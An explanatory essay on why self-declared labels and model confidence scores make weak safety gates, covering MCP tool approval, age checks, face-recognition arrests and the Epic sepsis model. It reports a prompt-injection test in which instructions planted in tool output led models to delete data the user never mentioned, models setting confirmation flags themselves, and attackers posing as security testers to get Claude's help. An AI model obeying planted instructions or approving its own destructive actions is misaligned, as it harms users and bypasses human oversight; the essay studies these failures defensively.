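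Even servers that try to get a person's confirmation can usually proceed without it. The researchers found 168 destructive tools that request confirmation through the host by default. If the host can't relay the request, 100 of these tools rely instead on a flag the model can set, 30 proceed without confirmation and 38 don't run.

Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 finished applications and 16 software development kits, which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host handles an ordinary tool call under its default settings. A second agent retraced 20 of the hosts and got the same result for all of them. Seven hosts ask the user before ordinary calls. One, Codex CLI, decides based on the annotations, and another leaves the decision to an AI classifier. The other 32, including all 16 development kits, have no approval step.

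*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), an earlier and broader survey, supports the same conclusion. Of the 1,723 GitHub applications it covered, 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until someone approves it, while 90.8% kept logs, which help explain a deletion afterwards but do not prevent it.

### Each side leaves it to the other

The destructive label made no difference on 39 of the 41 hosts. Seven of these ask about nearly everything anyway, and the other 32 ask about nothing. A server author who marks a tool as destructive therefore does almost nothing to protect the users of most hosts.

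The more common fault is that each side assumes the other checks. According to its instructions, one server that connects to mapping software skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Seven of the 25 applications gate ordinary calls. The makers of development kits leave approval to the programmers who use the kits. Twelve of the 16 kits offer some way to add an approval step, but all twelve leave it off by default. The proxy here is the existence of another party who could have checked, and it is easy to rely on because it takes no work.

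These are stated design choices, and nobody has documented that a deadline led to them. Time pressure may well explain why a programmer who builds on one of these kits never turns on the approval step, but that is only an assumption.

Yao and colleagues also ran some of the hosts against a harmless test server that stored a few notes. One application and four development kits deleted a note without asking anyone. Where the server required a confirmation flag, the model set it. In one group of 160 runs, the user had asked for the deletion. In 135 of those runs, the model set the flag on its first attempt, before the server requested it.

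The researchers then planted an instruction in a tool's output, telling the model to delete a second note that the user had not mentioned. They tried this with five inexpensive models on the four development kits. One model never deleted the second note, but the other four did so in 479 of 960 runs. On the server whose only protection was a destructive label, all 180 attempts succeeded. Stronger models might attempt the deletion less often, but a gate is supposed to work even when the model makes a mistake.

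### What it would cost to close the gap

The researchers paired each destructive tool in their sample with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs involving the 25 applications, the tool could run without any approval. The researchers then modelled three changes. In the last column of the table, "harmless" tools are those that the script flagged as suspicious but the AI models classified as safe.

| Default behavior, 25 applications | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses to act | Harmless tool triggers a question |
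|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label calls the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person confirms | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Having hosts relay servers' questions to users achieves little because so few servers ask any. If every destructive tool refused to run without the user's confirmation, all the unapproved calls would be stopped, but most of the tools would become useless because most hosts can't pass on the question. Some tools would refuse after the user had already said yes to the host, because the server can't detect that answer.

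The remaining option is for hosts to follow the protocol's own cautious defaults. This cuts the miss rate from 60.7% to 5.4% but raises the false-alarm rate from 32.5% to 82.6%. It is hard to say how annoying that would be in practice, because the study counts pairs of tools and hosts rather than actual calls. Users who get a prompt for nearly every action may stop reading the prompts, in which case the real improvement would be smaller than the miss rate suggests.

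The 5.4% is the closest available figure to a miss rate for the labels themselves. It counts tools that the researchers judged destructive but whose authors had labelled safe. Some of those authors may have been right, since the AI models called too many things destructive. But adding the tools that the script missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

Goodhart's law is another reason to treat 5.4% as a low estimate. Almost no host paid attention to the labels when the researchers measured that figure. If every host began to prompt users unless a tool was labeled safe, tool authors would want to add that label, if only to spare their users the prompts. A host could reduce this problem by accepting only the read-only label, but it would then prompt users even more often.

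Yao and colleagues also suggest letting a host declare to the server that it obtains human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody was asked for approval. This would also be a self-declared label, but a more defensible one, because the host works on the user's behalf and has little to gain from a false declaration. Its developers could still get it wrong.

### Self-declared age

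Many online services ask new users for their date of birth and accept the answer, so a child only has to type an earlier year. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, does not accept this method where the law requires reliable age checks. Its *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) lists self-declaration among the methods that are not capable of being "highly effective", along with debit card payments, which people under 18 can make, and terms of service that forbid children. The methods that can qualify include matching a face to an identity document, estimating age from a face and checking a credit card.

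In this case a documented deadline pushed companies away from the weak proxy. The UK's child-protection duties for social media and similar services took effect in July 2025. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that 32 pornography, social media and dating services completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of that year, up from 3 million in the first half.

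Four of the nine social media services in Ofcom's sample ask users for their age and then run a model that infers it from their behavior. Ofcom compared the number of accounts that each service treated as belonging to children with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' counts were consistently lower, which suggests that they had missed a significant proportion of their child users. The comparison is rough because Ofcom's estimates include people who browse without logging in. Ofcom still has "serious doubts" about some of these models and wants services to replace or supplement them unless the services can show that the models work. It also expects services to protect every user they have not yet determined to be an adult, including those who claim to be over 18.

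Chatbot companies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. Users who say they are under 18 get the extra safeguards automatically, while a claim to be an adult is only one of several signals. As with the evil bit, the admission is safe to act on, because hardly any adult would claim to be a minor to get a more restricted chatbot. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the restricted version, and adults can correct a mistake with a selfie. Since August 2026, OpenAI has also moved accounts it identifies as under 18 to a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens (Koh, *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, 2026).

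In March 2026 The Decoder, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI's age-estimation system had mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be around 12 million people. The error rate mattered because OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, which it has since postponed indefinitely.

A service that relies on stated age alone misses every minor who claims to be an adult. If 5% of minors do this, asking for a date of birth would beat OpenAI's model, which misses 12%, but if 40% do, the model is much better. The share who lie also depends on what they gain by lying. Teenagers have little reason to give a false age to get help with homework, but more reason if it gets them into an adult mode.

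Stronger checks don't guarantee results either. All four dating services in Ofcom's sample estimated age from faces and matched photo identification. Yet 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the duties took effect, though the samples were small (193 and 118 teenagers). The dating services later identified fewer than 0.04% of checked users as under 18. Very few children may have got through, or the services may have rarely noticed the ones who did. A company that reported this figure as the check's error rate would be replacing one proxy with another.

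### Claims of professional purpose

Someone who asks an AI model for help breaking into a computer may be a criminal or a tester the owner has hired to look for weaknesses. The two can make identical requests, and anyone can claim to be a tester. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that intruders had posed as security testers to get its model Claude to help with their attacks.

AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since set up verified-access programs. Security professionals apply, the company checks who they are, and its models then refuse them less often. This is better than taking a user's word, because an outsider can't get access just by claiming to be a security professional. The company also knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

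But these programs verify a person, while the safety judgment is about a particular request. A qualified tester with a real employer can still attack a system without permission, and a thief can steal a verified account. The authoritative signal is the system owner's consent. Certificate authorities already check for something close to this on websites. Before issuing a certificate, they may ask the applicant to place a particular file on the site, which only someone who controls the site can do. An AI company could require the same before its model helps probe that site. However, much security work has no such target. An analyst studying a piece of malware has no owner to ask, so the analyst's identity may be the best evidence available.

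Verification also excludes some honest people, such as a student learning security at home who has a legitimate purpose but no employer to confirm it.

### When a label is good enough

The arguments for self-declared labels are that they take almost no effort to collect, reveal little about the user and are right for most honest users. Each argument has some merit.

Cost is the weakest part of the case for trusting self-declared labels, at least for age. Ofcom found that the services in its sample paid a median of about £0.06 per age check, and none paid more than £0.30. If a share *q* of the users who claim to be adults are children, a check catches a share *d* of those children, and catching one prevents harm worth *L*, then a check that costs *c* is worth making when *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. For example, if 5% of claimed adults are children and the check catches 90% of them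 (both figures are invented), a 6p check is worth making when keeping one child out is worth more than £1.33.

The fee is only part of *c*. Many pornography sites lost a large share of their visitors after introducing checks, and some sites without checks gained visitors. Setting up the system also costs money, which is harder on small companies.

Privacy is a stronger argument. A face scan or an identity document gives a company much more information than a date of birth, which the user can make up. Honest adults have to provide that information because of what other people's children might do. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in ChatGPT's teen mode who objected less to the extra step than to giving up more personal details to correct the system's mistake. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety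 for Children*, written for a US technology policy institute, counts age verification among the ineffective ideas that lawmakers have copied from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Koh argues instead that governments should make age checks on chatbots mandatory. The dating figures give some support to Ambrose's doubts, but they don't show that asking for a date of birth would have worked any better.

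A gate exists for users whose labels are wrong, so it is largely irrelevant that labels are right for most honest users. That accuracy matters more where a lie gains nothing or a mistake does little damage. For example, a chatbot doesn't need to verify a user's age before giving them a soup recipe.

Five of the social media services in Ofcom's sample require users to complete an age check only if they try to open material reserved for adults. In any given month between July and November 2025, 2% to 5% of active UK users did so. The other users did not have to show their faces or documents, and a child could not open the adult material just by entering a false date of birth.

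Similarly, a host can accept a read-only label on a tool that looks up public train times but require stronger assurance for one that can reach a company's customer records. The MCP post recommends leaving guarantees to controls that don't depend on the label, such as network restrictions or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can access). For example, if the agent's database account has no permission to delete anything, a tool falsely labeled read-only can't use that account to delete data.

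## Model confidence as a safety threshold

A model's confidence is often the easiest signal to get when an engineer is building a gate, because the model can output it along with its answer. A content filter might rate a message as 97% likely to be harmless, or a coding agent might estimate a 95% chance that a command won't delete anything important. The engineer picks a cutoff, and the gate approves everything above it. Whether that is safe depends on how often the model is right at that score and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

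### Where the number comes from

A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless". It computes a raw number for each category, and a standard formula converts these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The scores look like probabilities, and on the training examples they may be close to accurate ones. But a large model can nearly memorize its training examples, and its highest score on a new input then tends to be too high.

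A language model writes its reply one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and gives every candidate token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would produce that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each wording gets a low probability even though both are right. A model can also give a high probability to a popular mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test which shows that models can reproduce common human misconceptions. Making the model answer with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", solves the wording problem, but the model can still repeat a popular mistake.

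The engineer can also ask the model how sure it is, which is possible even with commercial models that don't expose word probabilities. But the reply is only more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people talk when they feel sure, but not how often those people are right. And if the question is about an action the model itself proposed, the safety check relies on output from the same model it is meant to check.

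### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, about 900 are right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support model that labels messages as billing issues with 0.94 confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Software that acts on the label would misdirect 30 of every 100 messages, when its designer expected 6.

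The usual summary of such gaps is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). A tester sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, for example one bin for 80% to 90% and another for 90% to 100%. For each bin, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, and the sum runs over all bins. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and an ECE of 0.1 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

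A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide a large gap between confidence and accuracy in the bin at the safety cutoff. Suppose a model gives 900 answers at 99% confidence and 99% are right, and 100 answers at 95% confidence but only 85% are right. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.01, which looks excellent. But those 100 answers contain 15 of the model's 24 errors, and a gate with a 95% cutoff lets all 15 through.

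A confidence threshold works as a safety gate only if the score separates harmful cases from harmless ones, which even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed contract cancellations, 50 of them harmful, a model could rate every cancellation as 95% likely to be harmless. Its ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate the 50 harmful cancellations from the rest.

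The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence scores about 0.19. A model that is right 80% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores slightly worse, at 0.20.

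### What the costs imply

The right cutoff follows from the costs of the gate's two errors. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the cost of allowing a harmful action and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Approving the action has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Approval is cheaper when

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

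If allowing a harmful action is 200 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the gate should approve an action only when the chance of harm is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. A gate that approves at 95% confidence allows a 5% chance of harm, ten times that limit, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If only 85% of the actions with that score are actually safe, the chance of harm is 15%, thirty times the limit.

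Many of the approved actions will score well above the cutoff, so the average risk among approved actions is lower than the risk at the cutoff. But approving any action near the cutoff does more harm than good on average. At a 5% chance of harm, approving an action is as bad in expectation as needlessly blocking ten safe ones.

People can reasonably disagree about the ratio of 200, but the formula can also be used to calculate the ratio that a given cutoff implies. A cutoff of 95% is right only if allowing harm is 19 times as bad as a needless block. An engineer who picks 95% because it sounds strict is therefore treating the loss of a customer's database as about as bad as interrupting 19 people with an unnecessary question.

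A limit of 0.5% also requires more precision than most confidence figures have. If a model states its confidence in whole percentages, 99% means twice the permitted risk, and the only higher figure is 100%. By the same calculation as in the VA example, a team would need about 600 randomly chosen approvals, with no harmful actions among them, to show that the true rate of harmful actions is probably below 0.5%.

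### How well confidence matches accuracy

Recent studies mostly find that language models are overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state how confident they were in their answers and graded the replies with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a random guesser who reports the true odds. A team that picks the most accurate model for its safety gate may therefore get a worse confidence signal than a less accurate model would give.

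*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models of different families and sizes on mathematical problems and found an expected calibration error above 0.3 for all of them, mainly because of overconfidence. If all the error is overconfidence, a model whose confidence averages 90% is right less than 60% of the time.

Small models can be even more overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had been trained to follow instructions. When simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, they gave a figure close to 100% more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A gate with a 95% cutoff would approve nearly everything such a model assessed.

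*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, is reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Further training to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer makes its calibration worse, even when its accuracy improves. Preference training can also lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user. This is a serious weakness in a safety gate, because a user who insists that a command is harmless may raise the score that determines whether the command runs. The paper also cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

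Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The program typically rewards a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that this reward is the same whether the model is 51% or 99% confident, so nothing in the reward discourages high confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that confidence rises during this training and overconfidence gets worse.

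There is less evidence on unfamiliar inputs. Both *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cite earlier research for the claim that a model's confidence becomes less reliable when inputs differ from its training data. This is very likely true, but the builders of a particular gate have to measure how large the effect is there. The measurement matters because new kinds of attack and new types of command are unfamiliar inputs.

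Some results are more encouraging. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) showed that a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy could be read from the numbers models compute internally while producing an answer, but that this estimate was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and improved calibration by intervening on them. Both methods require access to a model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

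Word probabilities are easier to obtain, and in small models they distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The paper also cites a 2023 study which found that stated confidence can be better calibrated than word probabilities in models trained on human preferences. Both findings can be true, because a score can usually rank right answers above wrong ones even if it is too high for all of them.

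In these measurements, "accuracy" often means only that a program found the expected answer in the model's reply. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that a valid reply can fail an exact-match test because the answer key omits it, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is. A larger limitation for engineers building safety gates is that most of these tests use questions with known answers, such as facts and sums. A model's calibration on algebra is poor evidence of how well it can judge whether a command will destroy something that somebody needs.

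### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes much of language models' confident guessing to how developers grade them. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know".

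Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the remaining 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses on them, gets 6 right by luck and scores 76. The second ranks higher, although it made 24 errors and the first made none. Developers who compete on such rankings have a reason to train models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target, *t*, in its instructions and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 3 points at a target of 75% and 9 points at 90%. The formula is the same cost rule in another form, so a test would reproduce the gate in the previous example by deducting 200 points.

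"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding confidence targets to tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. Researchers had already designed separate tests that penalize wrong answers, but a developer can do badly on a specialist test and still lead the main rankings.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* suggests that training rewards have a direct effect too. If new scoring rules announce a penalty, a model might also decline more questions without declining the right ones, a distinction reflected in the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would follow a stated target. A team building a gate can at least apply the penalty in its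 own tests without waiting for the industry to change.

### Arrests after face-recognition searches

Police use of face recognition is an example of people misreading a score. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. The resulting *similarity score* is often given as a percentage, but it isn't the probability that the two photographs show the same person.

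The probability that a face recognition match is the right person depends heavily on the size of the database. Suppose a police force searches 10 million photographs, and the software gives two strangers a score above the cutoff once in every million comparisons. The search will return about 10 strangers. If the culprit is in the database and scores above the cutoff, each of the 11 candidates has roughly a 9% chance of being the right person. If the culprit isn't in it, all the candidates are innocent, however high their scores.

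Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, was one such candidate. Police in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. Dillon's lawsuit describes their surveillance images as poor in quality. The search ran on FACES, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office operates using Idemia's algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. It returned Dillon's photograph with a similarity score of 93%, and police arrested him in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), but Dillon needed nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record.

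The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, argues in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the police let the software "stand in for an investigation". In *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the ACLU lists evidence in Dillon's favor that it accuses the police of leaving out of their warrant application. Dillon lived five hours away and had told officers he had never been to the city, and a search of license-plate cameras had found no trace of his car near the restaurant.

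The police had a witness's choice from a photo line-up, though according to CBS News the complaint alleges that they never showed the victim any photographs. A line-up is a weak check on a face-recognition search because the software selects people who look like the suspect, and a witness who picks the closest likeness may only repeat the software's mistake. The license-plate search was a much better check because it didn't depend on Dillon's face.

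The sheriff's office that runs the system agrees that the score could not justify an arrest, and blames the officer who treated the result as grounds for one. It told ABC News that results "are never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. The Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment, and no court has yet decided who was at fault.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith's ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the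 department's policy already treated face recognition only as a source of leads.

False face-recognition matches can cause severe harm. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes how US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. CBS News counts more than a dozen publicly known false arrests after face-recognition searches. We can't calculate an error rate from this count because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many mistakes never became public.

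A stricter cutoff might have prevented some of these arrests, but people have argued for years about who should set it. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. The ACLU had used the default cutoff of 80%. Amazon replied that this setting suited everyday objects and that police should use at least 95%, a figure it soon raised to 99%. Amazon also said it had repeated the test at 99% with a larger set of photographs and found no false matches.

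Amazon was right that the setting matters, but its reply is also an argument against its own default, because under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a customer who changes nothing should get the cautious setting. Amazon's repeat test is incomplete evidence for 99%, since a stricter cutoff also finds fewer culprits. Confidence scores can't be compared directly across products. Dillon's 93% score would fall below a 95% cutoff, but it came from Idemia's algorithm, whose scale may be quite different from Amazon's.

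No account of these cases documents a deadline for the detectives or for the engineers who chose the defaults. In each arrest, an officer received a name based on the score, and people then decided to treat that name as an identification.

### The school alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland, was eating Doritos while waiting with friends for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert software, which searches school camera footage for guns, flagged an object in his hand. Police officers arrived with guns drawn. According to the lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, the officers made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

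*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Newsweek's report on the case, describes how the system is supposed to work. The software estimates the likelihood of a threat, and Omnilert's monitoring staff review everything above a set threshold. They forward the alerts that still look serious to the school district, where safety staff validate or cancel them. Only a validated alert should lead to a call to the police. Principals also receive the alerts, but "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

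The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police representative had seen that there was no gun and canceled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

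The principal had missed the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that anyone who did this on a phone could overlook the text message canceling the alert. The principal noticed the message only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The district said it had trained its principals, but it had no attendance records to prove this.

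The score played a small part in this, causing the system to send an unclear image to people who could judge it. Omnilert's reviewers let the image through, but the district's staff judged it correctly within two minutes. The principal then acted on an alert that was no longer valid. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in saving the result of an earlier check. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Reports of the case mention no deadline for the system's designers. The principal may well have felt rushed, but that is a presumption, and the alert had been cancelled eleven minutes earlier.

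It is hard to say whether the 90% was a reasonable estimate. The lawsuit claims that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. Matthews notes that the inspector general's finding was narrower. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flags required a call. But some of the others involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, and many probably had scores well below 90%. To judge the calibration, an investigator would need to know how many earlier flags scored about 90% and how many of those showed a real gun.

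A threshold that produces many false alarms isn't necessarily too low. Missing a gun in a school could lead to deaths. In a lawsuit against Omnilert, a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 claims that the system was running but failed to detect the attacker's handgun. A false alarm that stops with a reviewer takes only a minute or two, so it makes sense to flag objects even when a gun is unlikely. The district's mistake was to let the same flag reach armed officers without going through the reviewers. A false alarm could then also have led to a death, so sending officers should have required much stronger evidence.

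### Using confidence to decide what people review

A confidence score is well suited to deciding what a person should look at, which is what Omnilert's software did first. Adding human review changes when the gate should approve or block an action. If reviewing an action incurs a loss of *R* and the reviewer is always right, review has a lower expected loss than approval when *p* is above *R* / *H*, and a lower expected loss than blocking when *p* is below 1 − *R* / *B*. With *B* at 1, *H* at 200 and *R* at 0.2, the gate should approve actions with less than a 0.1% chance of harm, block those with more than an 80% chance and send the rest to a person. The standard for automatic approval is five times stricter than before because the alternative is now a review with a small loss instead of a block.

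The team then has to find out what the scores mean on its own cases. In an invented example, a company collects 10,000 commands from its coding agents, has engineers check every one and finds 200 harmful commands:

| Model's confidence that the command is safe | Commands | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% |
| 95% to 99% | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| Below 95% | 1,000 | 107 | 10.7% |

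Only the top group is below the 0.1% limit. If the gate approves that group and sends the rest to reviewers, it misses 3 of the 200 harmful commands, and the total cost is 3 × 200 + 4,000 × 0.2, or 1,400. Reviewing every command would cost 2,000. Approving everything above 95% would save another 3,000 reviews but miss 93 harmful commands, at a total cost of 18,800, which is clearly far worse than either alternative. The advantage of approving only the top group over reviewing everything is uncertain, since 3 harmful commands in a sample of 6,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.13%, which is above the limit.

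The gate in this example relies on the measured share of harmful commands in each group, so the model's percentages don't have to be accurate as long as they sort the commands reasonably well. The team could also correct the percentages by *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen to fit a set of checked cases. This lowers an overconfident model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks first.

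Neither correction lasts indefinitely. If harmful commands rose from 2% to 20% of all commands, and the model sorted them just as well as before, the share of harmful commands in the top group would rise from 0.05% to about 0.6%, six times the limit. A new version of the model can also change the scores suddenly. The team therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of the commands the gate approves, since reviewing only the commands it sends to people won't uncover the harmful ones it lets through. The gate should send a person any command of a type absent from the original sample, whatever its score.

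## Suppliers' documents, certificates and badges

A team that builds its own gate can check the scores against its own cases, but one that buys a model or downloads a tool starts with whatever the supplier provides. Somebody has often done some testing, but the buyer needs to find out who tested what, when, and for which use, even though it is tempting to assume that the testing is already done.

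A *model card* is a developer's summary of a model, including its training data, tests and intended uses. In a *SOC 2* report, an outside auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data. ISO 27001 is an international standard for much the same thing. The table shows what a buyer can usually expect from these and other common forms of reassurance.

| What the buyer holds | What somebody checked | Who checked it | When | What it is good for |
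|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Whatever the developer chose or had to disclose | The developer | Before release | Seeing which uses the developer had in mind |
| Accuracy figure | Performance on one set of cases | Usually the developer | Before release | Predicting results on similar cases |
| SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | The company's security procedures | An auditor the supplier pays | On one date or over some months | Judging how the company looks after data |
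| Publisher's name or "verified" badge | Who controls an account | The site that lists the product | Often once, at sign-up | Knowing whom to contact or blame |
| Passed scan | Whether a file shows known warning signs | The site or a security firm | On the day of the scan | Catching the faults the scanner looks for |

The last three rows have nothing to do with whether a model's answers are right. A company can guard its customers' data perfectly and still sell a model that misses most of the patients it is supposed to find.

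US regulators made the model card compulsory for one kind of product. A rule finalized in late 2023 required developers of certified health-records software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool, including how they had built, validated and maintained it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label in a letter about a federal proposal to abolish them. The health department's summary of that proposal, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists the model card among the requirements that the proposal would remove to reduce costs for developers and providers. The department also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

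That reason may be sound, since a hospital can't work out its own miss rate from a model card. But a hospital would check the card to see whether the developer tested the tool on patients like the hospital's, and that matters a great deal.

### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine has the best measurements of how well suppliers' figures hold up, because hospitals record what later happened to each patient.

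Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is hard to recognize while it is developing, and treatment depends on catching it in time. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic gave the model's *area under the curve* (AUC) as 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

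Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis, and got an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. These counts work out to a false-alarm rate of 17% among stays without sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

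Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, the university's health policy institute. Epic had counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model predicted which cases clinicians would recognize as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

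Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. But a hospital buys a warning system mainly for the patients whose doctors haven't noticed anything yet, and it could learn little about them from Epic's figure. The billing code was a proxy for sepsis, and hospitals adopted it along with Epic's model, most of them presumably without knowing.

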